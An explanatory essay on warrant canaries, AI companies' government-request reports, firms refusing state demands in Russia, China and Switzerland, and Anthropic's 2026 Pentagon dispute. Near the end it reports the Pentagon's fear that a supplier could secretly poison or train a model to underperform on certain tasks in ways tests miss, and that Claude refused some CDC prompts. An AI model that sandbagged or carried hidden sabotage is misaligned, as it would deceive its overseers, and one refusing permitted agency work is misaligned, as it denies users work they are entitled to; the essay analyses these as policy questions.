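### How a warrant canary is supposed to work

The bands and gag orders restrict what a firm can say after a demand arrives. A canary tries to get around this by making a statement beforehand. In 2002 the American librarian Jessamyn West designed a sign for libraries announcing that the FBI had not been there, and advising readers to watch for its removal. Internet companies later adopted the idea. Its legal theory has four steps:

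1. A firm that has received no secret demand is free to say so, and it repeats the statement on a schedule.
2. A demand arrives with a gag order, which forbids the firm to disclose it.
3. The statement is now false, so the firm stops publishing it.
4. To prevent the signal, the government would have to make the firm keep publishing something false.

The last step relies on the First Amendment, which usually prevents the government from forcing people to speak. In a passage reprinted by the legal research blog beSpacific, EFF wrote that it knew of no case in which a court had upheld compelled false speech. It acknowledged that no court had ruled on a canary.

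Many lawyers doubt that a judge would accept the distinction between speaking and going silent. The law on national security letters forbids a recipient to "disclose to any person" that the FBI has asked for records, and a prearranged signal discloses that about as clearly as a sentence would. Moxie Marlinspike, who founded the messaging service Signal, said the lawyers he had consulted expected the same consequences for removing a canary as for announcing the demand. A judge might not need to compel speech, since punishing the firm afterward for sending the signal could be enough.

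The *Twitter* ruling weakens the theory further. The Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny and still let the government stop Twitter from reporting "zero" for a particular kind of order. A court that accepts secrecy as a compelling reason to forbid a true statement might also accept it as a reason to compel a false one, though that would be a considerable step. Legislators can also ban the original statement, as Australia did in 2015 when it made it an offense to disclose whether a warrant exists for a journalist's telecommunications data. A provider there cannot lawfully start a canary for these warrants.

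### What happened when canaries disappeared

Apple's first transparency report, in November 2013, stated that the company had never received an order under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which the government used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. The statement was missing from Apple's next two reports. When journalists noticed in September 2014, many readers concluded that Apple had received such an order.

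The sentence's disappearance did not by itself prove that Apple had received a Section 215 order. The government had introduced the bands in January 2014, between Apple's first report and its second, and Apple had begun to use them. A firm that uses the combined band cannot report zero for one kind of order, so Apple may have removed the sentence to follow the new rules. Apple later said that it had received no orders for bulk data, but this does not rule out a narrower order.

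Reddit's case is more convincing. In January 2015 Reddit stated that it had never received a national security letter, a FISA order or any other classified request for user information. It left the statement out of its next annual report, published on March 31, 2016. When users asked why, its chief executive, Steve Huffman, said he had been advised not to comment either way. Most readers took his reply as confirmation that Reddit had received such a request. They were probably right, because Reddit could easily have given an innocent explanation, but it did not confirm their conclusion. If they were right, they still could not tell what kind of request it was, how many users it concerned or whether Reddit had complied.

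Only Riseup, a volunteer-run email service in Seattle used by political activists, later explained what had happened. It renewed its canary about every three months but missed the update due in November 2016. Some users feared that the government had taken control of the service or was reading activists' mail.

In February 2017, Riseup revealed that it had received two sealed FBI warrants. One concerned the contact address of a group that extorted money by threatening to knock websites offline, and the other concerned an account used for ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay. Riseup complied after exhausting its legal options, because its members risked jail for contempt and the organization might not have survived. It also had little sympathy for extortionists. The canary had correctly signaled a secret demand, but the worst fears about that demand were wrong.

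Riseup blamed the canary's wording, which was so broad that even a warrant for one criminal's account made it untrue, and users reacted as if everyone was in danger. The group replaced the canary with a narrower statement about threats to the whole service. Readers are more likely to learn of a demand from a broad canary, but they learn more about the demand when a narrow one disappears.

Outsiders also found it hard to follow many canaries at once. Canary Watch, a website run by the Calyx Institute for a coalition that included EFF and groups at Harvard and New York University, collected them in one place, according to the Calyx Institute's *Our new project*. When the coalition stopped in 2016, after about a year, the site listed almost seventy. Some canaries had disappeared and returned, some firms had missed an update, and other firms had taken down their whole website. EFF said that the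 project had achieved its goals and that no court order or government request had prompted the closure. According to NLnet's *Canarytail* page, a later project to standardize and automate canaries did not go ahead as planned.

### What AI companies publish

AI companies have adopted the usual form of transparency report. In their reports, they count demands for information about their users, including what people type into a chatbot and what it answers.

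| Company and period | Requests for account records | Requests for content | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 | 2 | 0 |

Requests to OpenAI rose about elevenfold in 18 months, from 71 to 794. The number of users also grew, and investigators were probably learning that chat histories can be evidence, but the figures don't show how much each contributed. In the second half of 2025, the company disclosed data in response to 62 of 75 requests for content and 146 of 224 for account records, according to OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data*. The company disclosed data for only one of ten emergency requests, which come without a court order or subpoena and which it can decide whether to grant.

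Anthropic's *Government Requests Report* shows that the company disclosed data in response to the two requests for content it received and 7 of the 20 requests for account records. It also received seven requests to preserve data while investigators sought a legal order. These numbers are too small to show that Anthropic is stricter than OpenAI. When Anthropic updated its *Transparency Hub* on July 23, 2026, it gave figures for banned accounts up to June, but its latest report on government requests still ended in December 2025.

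OpenAI and Anthropic chose different bands for reporting national security demands. OpenAI reported 0–249 demands affecting 0–249 accounts for the second half of 2025. Anthropic uses the narrowest band, which has the longest reporting delay, and reported 0–99 demands targeting 0–99 accounts for 2024. If it keeps using that band, it cannot publish its 2026 figures until the end of 2027, and a handful of secret demands would still appear as "0–99".

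Larger companies, for which AI is only part of the business, publish similar reports. Google's counts cover user accounts across its services, so they do not show how many requests concerned its Gemini chatbot. Microsoft's twice-yearly *Government Requests for Customer Data Report* covers law enforcement, national security and civil demands. Apple's *Transparency Report* for the second half of 2025 defines its subject more broadly, as requests for information from Apple "or actions by" the company. That definition could include an order to build something, but British law forbids Apple to reveal the government's secret notices without permission.

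### Demands for models and weights

OpenAI's and Anthropic's transparency reports have no category for government demands for a model or its weights. OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026) covers only requests for information about users. No AI lab appears to keep a warrant canary about demands for its weights. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from these reports whether a government has made such a demand.

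The public has learned about some government demands concerning models in other ways, because the companies were able to disclose them and chose to. In June 2026 OpenAI announced in a blog post that it was limiting the release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the US government's request, according to Bernama's *OpenAI Limits Release Of New Model After US Government Request* (2026). Anthropic also made its dispute with the Pentagon public.

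Adding a row for model weights to the usual transparency report table would help little, because counts are most useful for frequent events. A lab may receive hundreds of requests for user data in six months, but one demand for its weights would matter more than all of them. If the demand came as a FISA order, the lab could only report it within a band starting at zero, so readers couldn't tell whether it had received any orders. The bands cover only FISA orders and national security letters. If the demand came by another route, the lab's freedom to report it would depend on any secrecy rule, classification or contract attached to it.

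A canary is better suited to a rare event. A lab could state every month that it had never given a government a copy of its weights or received an order to do so. A warrant for one user's chats would not make such a narrow statement false, which avoids Riseup's problem. But the lab would have to specify what the statement covers. A government might run the model on its own secure computers under a contract, which could give it a copy of the weights without any compulsion. An official might also ask informally, or demand access to the model without taking a copy. A lab that already supplies weights to a government customer could truthfully say only that no one had forced it to.

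Readers would also have to trust that whoever signed the statement knew the facts. If officials allowed only a few cleared employees to know about a demand, a colleague without clearance could keep publishing the canary in good faith. The lab could require a signature from someone who would have to know about a demand, such as the head of the team that controls the weights. That would make the canary more reliable, but the signer would find it harder to argue that dropping the statement was not a disclosure.

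After Riseup's canary lapsed, worried users could move their future mail elsewhere. But if a lab's canary disappeared after the lab had handed over its weights, the government would already have a copy, whether or not customers left. To warn customers before a transfer, the canary would have to cover receiving a demand as well as complying with it, and the lab would have to delay compliance long enough for them to react.

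## Refusals in Russia, China and Switzerland

Apple and Microsoft refused their own government's demands while independent courts weighed their objections, and nobody tried to take either company from its owners. In Russia and China, judges offered companies less protection and founders risked losing more. Switzerland has independent courts, but Proton, an email company based there, began moving its servers abroad while the rules it objected to were still in draft.

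### VKontakte and the Ukrainian protesters

VKontakte is a Russian social network similar to Facebook. It had some 80 million users when its co-founder and chief executive, Pavel Durov, fell out with the authorities, according to Institutional Investor's *Kremlin Leans on Russian Zuckerberg for Ukraine Secrets*. On December 13, 2013, the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, demanded personal data on the organizers of 18 groups that supported Euromaidan, the protest movement against Ukraine's president. Durov answered with "an unconditional no", in The Daily Dot's translation. He said that Ukrainian users were not under Russian jurisdiction and that giving up their data would betray them. Microsoft made a similar argument about Ireland to a federal judge, while Durov made his publicly on his VKontakte page, four months after he refused.

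Pavel Durov, the founder of VKontakte, sold his shares in January 2014. He owned only 12 percent of the company but controlled it because the billionaire Alisher Usmanov had let him vote another 40 percent, according to Global Voices' *Censorship by Litigation in Russia?* (2014). When he sold, he said he wanted to be rid of possessions. In April he said he had sold so that nobody could use the stake to pressure him. "Property in Russia is a lever for pressure on its owner", he told a St. Petersburg newspaper. He also said that in March he had resisted an order from Moscow prosecutors to close a group run by the opposition politician Alexei Navalny, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Did the Kremlin just 'unfriend' the founder of Russia's Facebook?*.

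Durov announced his resignation on April 1, then called it a joke. On April 21 VKontakte dismissed him, saying that he had not properly withdrawn a resignation letter he had submitted a month earlier. The next day he announced that he had left Russia. Later that year Mail.ru, an internet group in which Usmanov was a leading shareholder, bought the rest of VKontakte.

The demand is fairly well documented, because The Moscow Times' *Vkontakte Founder Says Sold Shares Due to FSB Pressure* (2014) reported that Durov posted a copy of what he said was the FSB's order. The evidence that he lost the company because he refused is weaker. It rests largely on his own account, which he had changed, and he had been quarreling with another large shareholder over control since 2013. But he sold within weeks of refusing the FSB, and his later explanation is plausible. Either way, his refusal could protect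 the protesters' data only while he ran VKontakte, because the data stayed on its servers when he left.

### Telegram and the failed block

Durov ran his next company, the messaging service Telegram, from abroad. Russia was his home state but not really Telegram's, so the FSB had less to threaten.

Laws that President Vladimir Putin signed in 2016 require messaging services to keep records of communications for a year and the messages themselves for six months. Services must hand over both on request, along with whatever is needed to decrypt them, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The FSB does not need a judge's approval. A department head or deputy signs a written demand and sends it by registered mail, and the authorities can block a service that ignores it.

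In July 2017 the FSB demanded information that would help it decrypt the messages of six Telegram users it suspected of terrorism. Telegram refused. According to a European court judgment reproduced by lagen.nu, the company said that all six had switched on "secret chats", which only the participants' devices can decrypt, so it could comply only by building a back door that weakened encryption for everyone. Apple had also used the defense of technical inability, and Telegram's version had a similar limit, because Telegram holds the keys to its ordinary chats, which it stores on its own servers.

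A Moscow court fined Telegram 800,000 rubles (about $14,000 at the time). On April 13, 2018, another Moscow court ordered internet providers to block the app. Russia's Supreme Court sided with the FSB that August, according to The Moscow Times' *Top Russian Court Rules in Favor of FSB Telegram Encryption Demands* (2018).

Telegram responded to the block by moving its traffic to addresses belonging to Amazon and Google, and the regulator, Roskomnadzor, blocked millions of them. Many unrelated services became unreachable, as Verfassungsblog (2024) recounts, but most Telegram users stayed connected. Roskomnadzor lifted the block in June 2020, citing Durov's willingness to fight terrorism, and did not mention keys.

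Durov said that Telegram's Russian audience had doubled since 2018, to at least 30 million. Its worldwide audience also doubled in that period, from 200 million to 400 million. The block therefore did not noticeably slow Telegram's growth in Russia, and there is no sign that the refusal won it extra users.

Anton Podchasov, a Russian user, challenged the FSB's order along with 34 other people. They lost in Russia, but in February 2024 the European Court of Human Rights held that the order violated the right to privacy. *European Court Prohibits Authorities From Ordering Companies to Decrypt User Content* (Ravia and Hammer, 2024) describes the ruling as a ban on such orders. The ruling has had no practical effect in Russia because the country left the European human rights convention in 2022. It may be more useful to companies in Britain and Switzerland, which are still parties to the convention.

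Russia later blocked Telegram again. On July 29, 2026, days after Putin's spokesman talked of unblocking the app, the FSB announced an international search for Durov and charged him with aiding terrorism, according to AndroidInsider.ru's *Россия объявила Павла Дурова в розыск* (2026). Officials said saboteurs were recruiting through Telegram, but Durov disputed that this was the real reason, according to ntv's *Telegram-Gründer Durow steht nun auf russischer Terrorliste* (2026). By July 31, weeks before parliamentary elections, Russia had designated him a "terrorist" and an "extremist", according to RFE/RL's *Russia Designates Telegram Founder Pavel Durov As A 'Terrorist'*. The government now promotes a domestic messenger, Max, so blocking Telegram probably does it less harm than in 2018.

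Durov's move abroad put him out of the FSB's reach, but French police arrested him in August 2024, and the charges included refusing to give the authorities information. The next month Telegram said that it would respond to valid legal requests by disclosing the phone numbers and IP addresses of users who broke its rules.

### Yandex keeps its keys

Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, could not operate from abroad as Telegram did, because most of its staff, customers and revenue were in Russia. In June 2019 the news site RBC reported that the FSB had demanded the encryption keys for Yandex's email and file storage several months earlier. *Russian internet giant Yandex takes rare stand against state snooping*, in The Christian Science Monitor, reported that the FSB had given the company ten days to comply. Yandex had not handed over the keys because they could expose passwords for all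 its services, according to a Reuters story carried by NDTV.

Yandex was much more polite than Durov. Meduza's *Russian tech giant facing FSB requests for its encryption keys* (2019) quotes the company as saying that it shared the FSB's concern for security but that "law enforcement is possible without violating the privacy of user data". Two days after RBC's report, Deputy Prime Minister Maxim Akimov publicly promised to protect Yandex because of its importance to the economy. On the same day, the head of Roskomnadzor told TASS (2019) that Yandex would not give up its keys but had evidently found an "acceptable solution" for supplying the information the FSB needed. Yandex avoided a fine and a block, but because neither side published the terms, outsiders cannot tell how much privacy its users kept.

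Soon afterward, a member of parliament, Anton Gorelkin, proposed a law that would have capped foreign ownership of important internet companies. He admitted that it was aimed at Yandex and Mail.ru, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2019). Yandex's parent company was Dutch, most of its share capital traded on NASDAQ, and its founder, Arkady Volozh, a citizen of Malta, held 49.2 percent of the votes. In November 2019 Yandex gave a new Russian foundation a veto over sales of large stakes and some deals involving users' data, and Gorelkin withdrew his bill. Nothing shows that the bill was punishment for the dispute over keys.

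Control of Yandex changed after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The European Union placed sanctions on Volozh in 2022, and he resigned as chief executive. In July 2024 the Dutch parent finished selling the Russian business to Russian investors for about $5.4 billion. Russian rules required sellers from "unfriendly" countries to accept a discount of at least half. The war explains the sale far better than the 2019 refusal does. But the sale also gave Yandex's new owners the encryption keys, and they had fewer ties abroad to help them resist another demand.

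### Ant, Tencent and the credit bureau

The Chinese case is harder to judge because neither Ant Group nor Tencent announced a refusal. Ant, the financial affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba, and Tencent, which runs the WeChat app, both had businesses that scored consumers' credit. In 2018 China's central bank launched a single bureau, Baihang, to do this work. According to Caixin Global's *Launch of Unified Platform Boots Private Firms From Personal Credit Business* (2018), an industry association held 36 percent of Baihang, and eight private firms, including subsidiaries of Ant and Tencent, split the rest equally. TechNode's *Tencent, Alibaba refuse to disclose user data to state-backed credit company* (2019) reported that the central bank expected these shareholders to hand over their data without trouble.

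In September 2019 the *Financial Times*, citing two people familiar with the project, reported that Alibaba and Tencent were withholding their customers' loan data. According to PYMNTS, a Baihang employee said the bureau wanted names, identity and phone numbers, and borrowing and repayment records. More than 700 other companies were supplying data.

Anonymous sources support the claim that the two companies held back, but the companies' motive has to be inferred. Repayment records help a lender choose good borrowers, so sharing them through Baihang would have helped competitors. This commercial motive seems more likely than a wish to protect customers' privacy, for which there is little evidence. Both companies may also have been losing interest in credit scoring. That month the heads of Ant and Tencent gave up formal posts at their credit subsidiaries. The companies called this routine,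 but observers thought they had little hope of getting a license, according to Caixin Global's *Ant Financial, Tencent Pull Back From Credit Scoring Business* (2019).

Ant's serious trouble began a year later, in October 2020, when Jack Ma, who had founded Alibaba and controlled Ant, accused Chinese banks of operating like pawnshops. Days later regulators stopped Ant's share sale, which would have raised more than $34 billion, and then made the company restructure. As part of the restructuring, Ant's consumer-credit service, Huabei, said in September 2021 that it would share its data with the central bank's own credit database, which is separate from Baihang (Quartz's *Ant Group is opening its consumer credit data trove to Beijing*). Customers who did not consent could no longer use Huabei, the Macau Daily Times reported. In January 2023 Ma gave up control of Ant, and that July regulators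 fined the company about $1 billion.

The evidence suggests that regulators acted against Ant for reasons other than its withholding of data. In *Ant Group Raises White Flag*, Cho dated the tightening to Ma's speech. Regulators also had financial reasons to act, since Ant arranged huge numbers of consumer loans while keeping only about 2 percent of the lending on its own books. Tencent is the best comparison because it had reportedly withheld the same data, yet its founder kept his position. Regulators fined its payments business heavily in 2023 but did not restructure the company as they did Ant.

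After Ant gave in, the central bank ordered more than a dozen firms, including Tencent, to share data with Baihang and a second state-backed bureau, Pudao, and some resisted, according to Central Banking's *PBoC pushes big techs to hand over user data, report says*. Caixin Global's *Ant Group Likely to Sell Stake in China's First Personal Credit Reporting* (2024) reported that Ant was likely to sell its share of Baihang to Tencent, which would double Tencent's stake to 16 percent. The state evidently did not see Tencent's earlier reluctance as a reason to exclude it.

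### Proton prepares to leave

Proton, based in Geneva, sells encrypted email and other privacy services. It obeys valid Swiss orders, and in 2021 it logged and handed over the IP address of a French climate activist. Its current dispute is over a proposed rule, so it has not yet had to defy the government.

In 2021 Swiss courts ruled that Proton and Threema, a messaging company, did not have the heavier surveillance duties of telephone companies. In January 2025 the government proposed an ordinance that would have extended many of those duties to online services. Services with more than 5,000 users would have had to identify users on request and store data such as internet addresses, according to Bodoky's *SPTO revision*. Those with more than a million would also have had to keep metadata, such as location, for six months. Opponents could not force a referendum because the proposal was an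 ordinance, not a statute.

Proton's chief executive, Andy Yen, said Russia was the only country in Europe with a roughly equivalent law. The comparison goes too far, since Russia also makes services store the content of messages. According to The Record, a Swiss official, Jean-Louis Biberstein, told a news outlet that strict safeguards would prevent mass surveillance and that the police needed the powers to fight cyberattacks, organized crime and terrorism.

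In July 2025 Proton launched an AI assistant, Lumo, on servers in Germany and said that it would move most of its physical infrastructure out of Switzerland. Tom's Guide's *Proton refuses to be 'held hostage' by controversial Swiss surveillance law* reported that Proton was also building facilities in Norway for 100 million Swiss francs. Yen did not want to leave Switzerland entirely, according to Heise's *Surveillance*. Samuel Bendahan, a Socialist member of parliament, shared Proton's concerns about surveillance but said that in a democracy "the right way is to argue, not threaten to leave", according to Le News' *Proton freezes Swiss investment over surveillance fears* (2025).

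Moving servers abroad gives Proton only limited protection. As long as the company remains Swiss, a Swiss court may still order it to produce data it controls in Germany, much as American law now covers data Microsoft stores in Ireland. The new servers are mainly useful as preparation for moving the company itself.

The government has retreated for now. On December 10, 2025, parliament accepted a motion to revise the proposal (TechRadar, *Switzerland will revise proposed law change after backlash from tech industry*). The justice department then commissioned an outside assessment and planned a second consultation, which had not yet taken place as of July 2026. The reform was still in dispute in September 2026 (Zhang, 2026, *Switzerland juggles fighting crime against threat to tech-privacy industry*).

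Proton's threat to leave probably helped, but parties from the Greens to the right-wing SVP had already opposed the draft by May 2025, before Proton announced its move (Le News' *Swiss digital surveillance plan heavily criticised* (2025)). The economic case against the draft is also less certain than its headline figures suggest. *Regulierungsfolgenabschätzung* (Altorfer, Arnold and colleagues, 2026) estimated that the draft could cost the digital-trust sector between 3 billion and 36 billion francs by 2035. The study's sponsor, the Geneva innovation foundation FONGIT, was an early investor in Proton. The study also found that foreign competitors were already using the uncertainty against Swiss firms when bidding for business customers. If so, the proposal was hurting customer trust while it was still a draft.

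### Courts, owners, exits and users

Independent courts gave Proton mostly temporary protection. Because of the 2021 rulings, the government needed new rules to impose heavier duties, and it had to propose them openly, which let opponents organize. Telegram's users won at the European Court of Human Rights almost six years after the blocking order, by which time Russia no longer accepted the court's authority.

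Dispersed ownership protected companies less than one might expect. Yandex's many foreign shareholders gave Gorelkin a reason to attack it, and Durov depended at VKontakte on votes that someone else could withdraw. Telegram had a single dominant owner but little property within Russia's reach. The location of an owner's assets seems to matter more than the number of owners. In the American cases, the government directed its legal pressure at the companies, but Durov and Ma each lost control of a company he had built.

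A firm's ability to leave a country helps its customers only if it can take their data along. Durov left Russia without VKontakte's data, and Yandex's foreign shareholders sold out at a heavy discount, leaving the Russian business behind. Proton's threat to leave Switzerland is stronger because it can copy its systems abroad before any new rule takes effect, and Swiss politicians want it to stay.

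Telegram's popularity protected it in 2018 because users could still reach the app despite Russia's block. Ant's payment app, Alipay, had around a billion users, but they gave the company little protection. Ant needed licenses, partner banks and approval for its share sale, so regulators could force it to change without blocking the app.

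## Anthropic and the Pentagon: the refusal and the court rulings

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, refused an access demand from the American government in February 2026. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. The government had relied on the courts to make Apple and Microsoft comply when they refused access demands, but this time the company had to sue. Anthropic brought two cases, winning nearly all of one and losing the other, so part of the ban is still in force.

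### Two uses that Anthropic would not allow

American intelligence and defense agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon had Claude Gov, a version built for national security work, which it used through other companies' platforms. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the facts, most of which Anthropic and the Pentagon agreed on. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting the company for 18 months. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

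Throughout this period, a usage policy limited what the military could do with Claude. It had fewer restrictions than the policy for ordinary customers and permitted offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human making the decision.

In the fall of 2025, the two sides began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the department, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions.

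The Pentagon asked for permission to use Claude in ways that Anthropic's usage policy prohibited. It did not demand custody of the model's weights or anyone's data. Anthropic was already supplying models that ran on computers it did not control. The usage policy was only a contract term that the company had no technical means of enforcing, and it could not see what military users typed. The Pentagon could probably have broken the rules without Anthropic finding out, unless Claude's training made it refuse.

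Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, the dispute was less about the Pentagon's plans than about whether a supplier could prohibit those uses.

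Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the company's reasons in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon. On surveillance, he wrote that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address. Anthropic also worried that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. The phrase "all lawful uses" does not protect against this, since a new kind of surveillance may be lawful only because Congress has not yet considered it. Amodei objected to autonomous weapons on the narrower ground that Claude was not yet reliable enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. That objection would weaken if the models improved. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

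Meanwhile, both sides argued their case publicly. On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to include an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services, so exempting Anthropic would have undercut a general rule. Amodei published a long essay that month calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, and newspapers began reporting on the talks.

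### The ultimatum and the refusal

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities." He called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He did not say that Claude was unsafe or insecure. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday, February 27, to accept all lawful uses.

If Anthropic refused, he said, the Pentagon would immediately designate it a supply-chain risk, a procurement label that excludes a supplier from sensitive government systems on security grounds. It would also stop Anthropic from working with the Pentagon, its partners or any other agency. He said he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

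These two threats conflicted, since one implied that Claude was too dangerous to use and the other that it was essential. Hegseth could have believed both, because an army can depend on a supplier it distrusts. But forcing a supposed saboteur to keep supplying the software would make little sense as protection against sabotage.

Amodei refused publicly on February 26. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he wrote that the company "cannot in good conscience" provide the access Hegseth wanted.

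Trump responded at 3:47 p.m. on February 27, more than an hour before the deadline. In a post on Truth Social, he called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and directed every federal agency to stop using its technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. He threatened civil and criminal consequences if Anthropic did not help during that period.

A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do business with Anthropic. Read literally, the ban would have stopped a firm that sold boots to the army from using Claude to write its advertisements. He also said Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

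Federal agencies began cutting off Claude within hours. State Department officials told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic, and the National Nuclear Security Administration issued stop-work orders. Anthropic later told the court that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

The Pentagon completed the paperwork afterward. Michael wrote a four-page risk assessment dated March 2, and Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here". Anthropic received the designation letter the same day. On March 5, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems within 180 days.

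Parloff (2026), in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, called the designation unprecedented.

### Two statutes with different wording

Hegseth relied on two statutes that let the government exclude suppliers for similar reasons but define the danger differently. The wording in the table comes from Lin's order and from CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade group that supported Anthropic.

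| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defense legislation that Congress drafted in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | No mention of an adversary |
| What the supplier might do | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" it |
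| What Hegseth's designation barred | Supplying the Pentagon's national security systems | Supplying goods or services to the Pentagon, directly or as a subcontractor |
| Warning to the supplier | The statute requires none | Notice and a chance to respond, with a shortened procedure for urgent security needs |
| Where to challenge it | A federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit |

Section 3252 requires the government to connect the supplier with something hostile. Congress passed the law out of concern that a global technology industry left military systems open to attack, and the Pentagon's 2012 instructions referred to foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements". The later statute replaced "subvert" with "manipulate", which can describe innocent acts, such as a pilot manipulating an aircraft's controls.

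Having two designations also protected the government, because Anthropic had to defeat both, in different courts, to get back into Pentagon work. It filed both cases on March 9. In its brief to the D.C. Circuit, Anthropic (2026) said it did not receive the formal § 4713 determination until March 19, ten days after it sued to challenge it.

### The government's case

When commanders plan, they assume their equipment will do anything the law allows. A supplier that forbids some lawful uses gains what Michael called an "operational veto". He swore that at a meeting on December 4, 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two limits. Anthropic may have meant this as a concession, but an officer facing an incoming attack could hardly wait for the company to respond. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted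 any other role in operations.

Michael also pointed to two incidents. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, found that the model refused some of the agency's prompts. Later an Anthropic executive asked a military software vendor about Claude's use in an operation. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the refusals, and Amodei told the Pentagon that he had no objection to the operation. Neither incident resembles sabotage, but they gave officials some reason to think that Anthropic's rules, or Claude's training, might one day get in the way.

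The government's best security argument was that AI models are hard to inspect. Engineers can check ordinary software line by line, but nobody can predict everything a model will do by reading its weights. A supplier that disapproved of its customer could train the next version to perform badly at certain tasks, and tests might miss it. The Pentagon therefore has to rely on the good faith of whoever trains the model, and Michael wrote that it no longer trusted Anthropic. But the same argument applies to every AI company. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other models of its kind, which left distrust of Anthropic as the only reason to single it out.

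Its lawyers added that canceling Anthropic's own contracts would not have been enough, because Claude could still come in through other companies' products. Lin answered that Michael had not mentioned this problem in his assessment and that ordinary procurement rules seemed able to deal with it.

Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, made the government's broader case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He argued that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but that courts should give more weight to the uncertainty created when a critical supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". He was the only outsider to file a brief supporting the Pentagon in the D.C. Circuit, while fifteen briefs supported Anthropic, including one from employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google.

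This is a strong case for the Pentagon to stop buying Claude, and Anthropic had offered to make that easy. It is a weaker case for calling the company a security threat, and it hardly explains why the Treasury Department or a contractor's civilian business had to stop using Claude too.

### Whether Anthropic could switch Claude off

Michael's risk assessment warned that Anthropic might disable Claude, or change its behavior, "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if it thought that the military had crossed one of its limits. This would have been a good reason to remove Claude at once, but the evidence did not support it. Sworn statements from two Anthropic executives described how a model reaches the Pentagon:

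1. Anthropic trains a model and gives it to the Pentagon or to one of its main contractors.
2. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies test the model's security and try it on prompts that resemble the intended work. Anthropic responds to feedback but does not run or supervise the tests.
3. If the model passes, the Pentagon puts it into use. From then on the model does not change. Anthropic cannot access it, alter it, shut it down or read the prompts.
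4. To provide a different version, Anthropic must train a new model, which goes through the same tests before it replaces the old one.

Claude Gov does include a safeguard that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the safeguard cannot block anything.

The company had an interest in describing its technology this way. But the government offered no evidence against the description and soon changed its own account. On March 17 Michael swore that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the danger of updates. By the summer the government's lawyers said that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern", and that the Pentagon feared Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future model.

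Lin answered that there was no emergency, because the Pentagon tested every new model and decided for itself whether to use it. That seems right about the urgency, but testing doesn't entirely remove the fear, since a model can pass every test and still misbehave in a situation its users did not foresee. Still, the government had no evidence that Anthropic had tampered with a model or planned to.

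Apple redesigned the iPhone so that the company could not easily help the police. Anthropic similarly cannot reach a model after it is deployed. This helped Anthropic rebut the charge of sabotage, but it also means the company cannot enforce its two limits once the Pentagon has the model. It then depends on its contract and on whatever the model learned in training.

### Opposite results in the spring

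On March 26 Lin issued a preliminary injunction, which blocked Trump's and Hegseth's directives and the § 3252 designation while the case continued. She did not require the Pentagon to use Claude, and it could still move to other suppliers by lawful means. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay. Both sides then agreed to put the appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit decided the other case.

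The D.C. Circuit was less sympathetic to Anthropic. On April 8, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), three judges refused to suspend the § 4713 designation in an unsigned order with no recorded dissent. They said the case raised "novel and difficult questions" but did not try to answer them, and compared only the harm each side would suffer while the case was pending.

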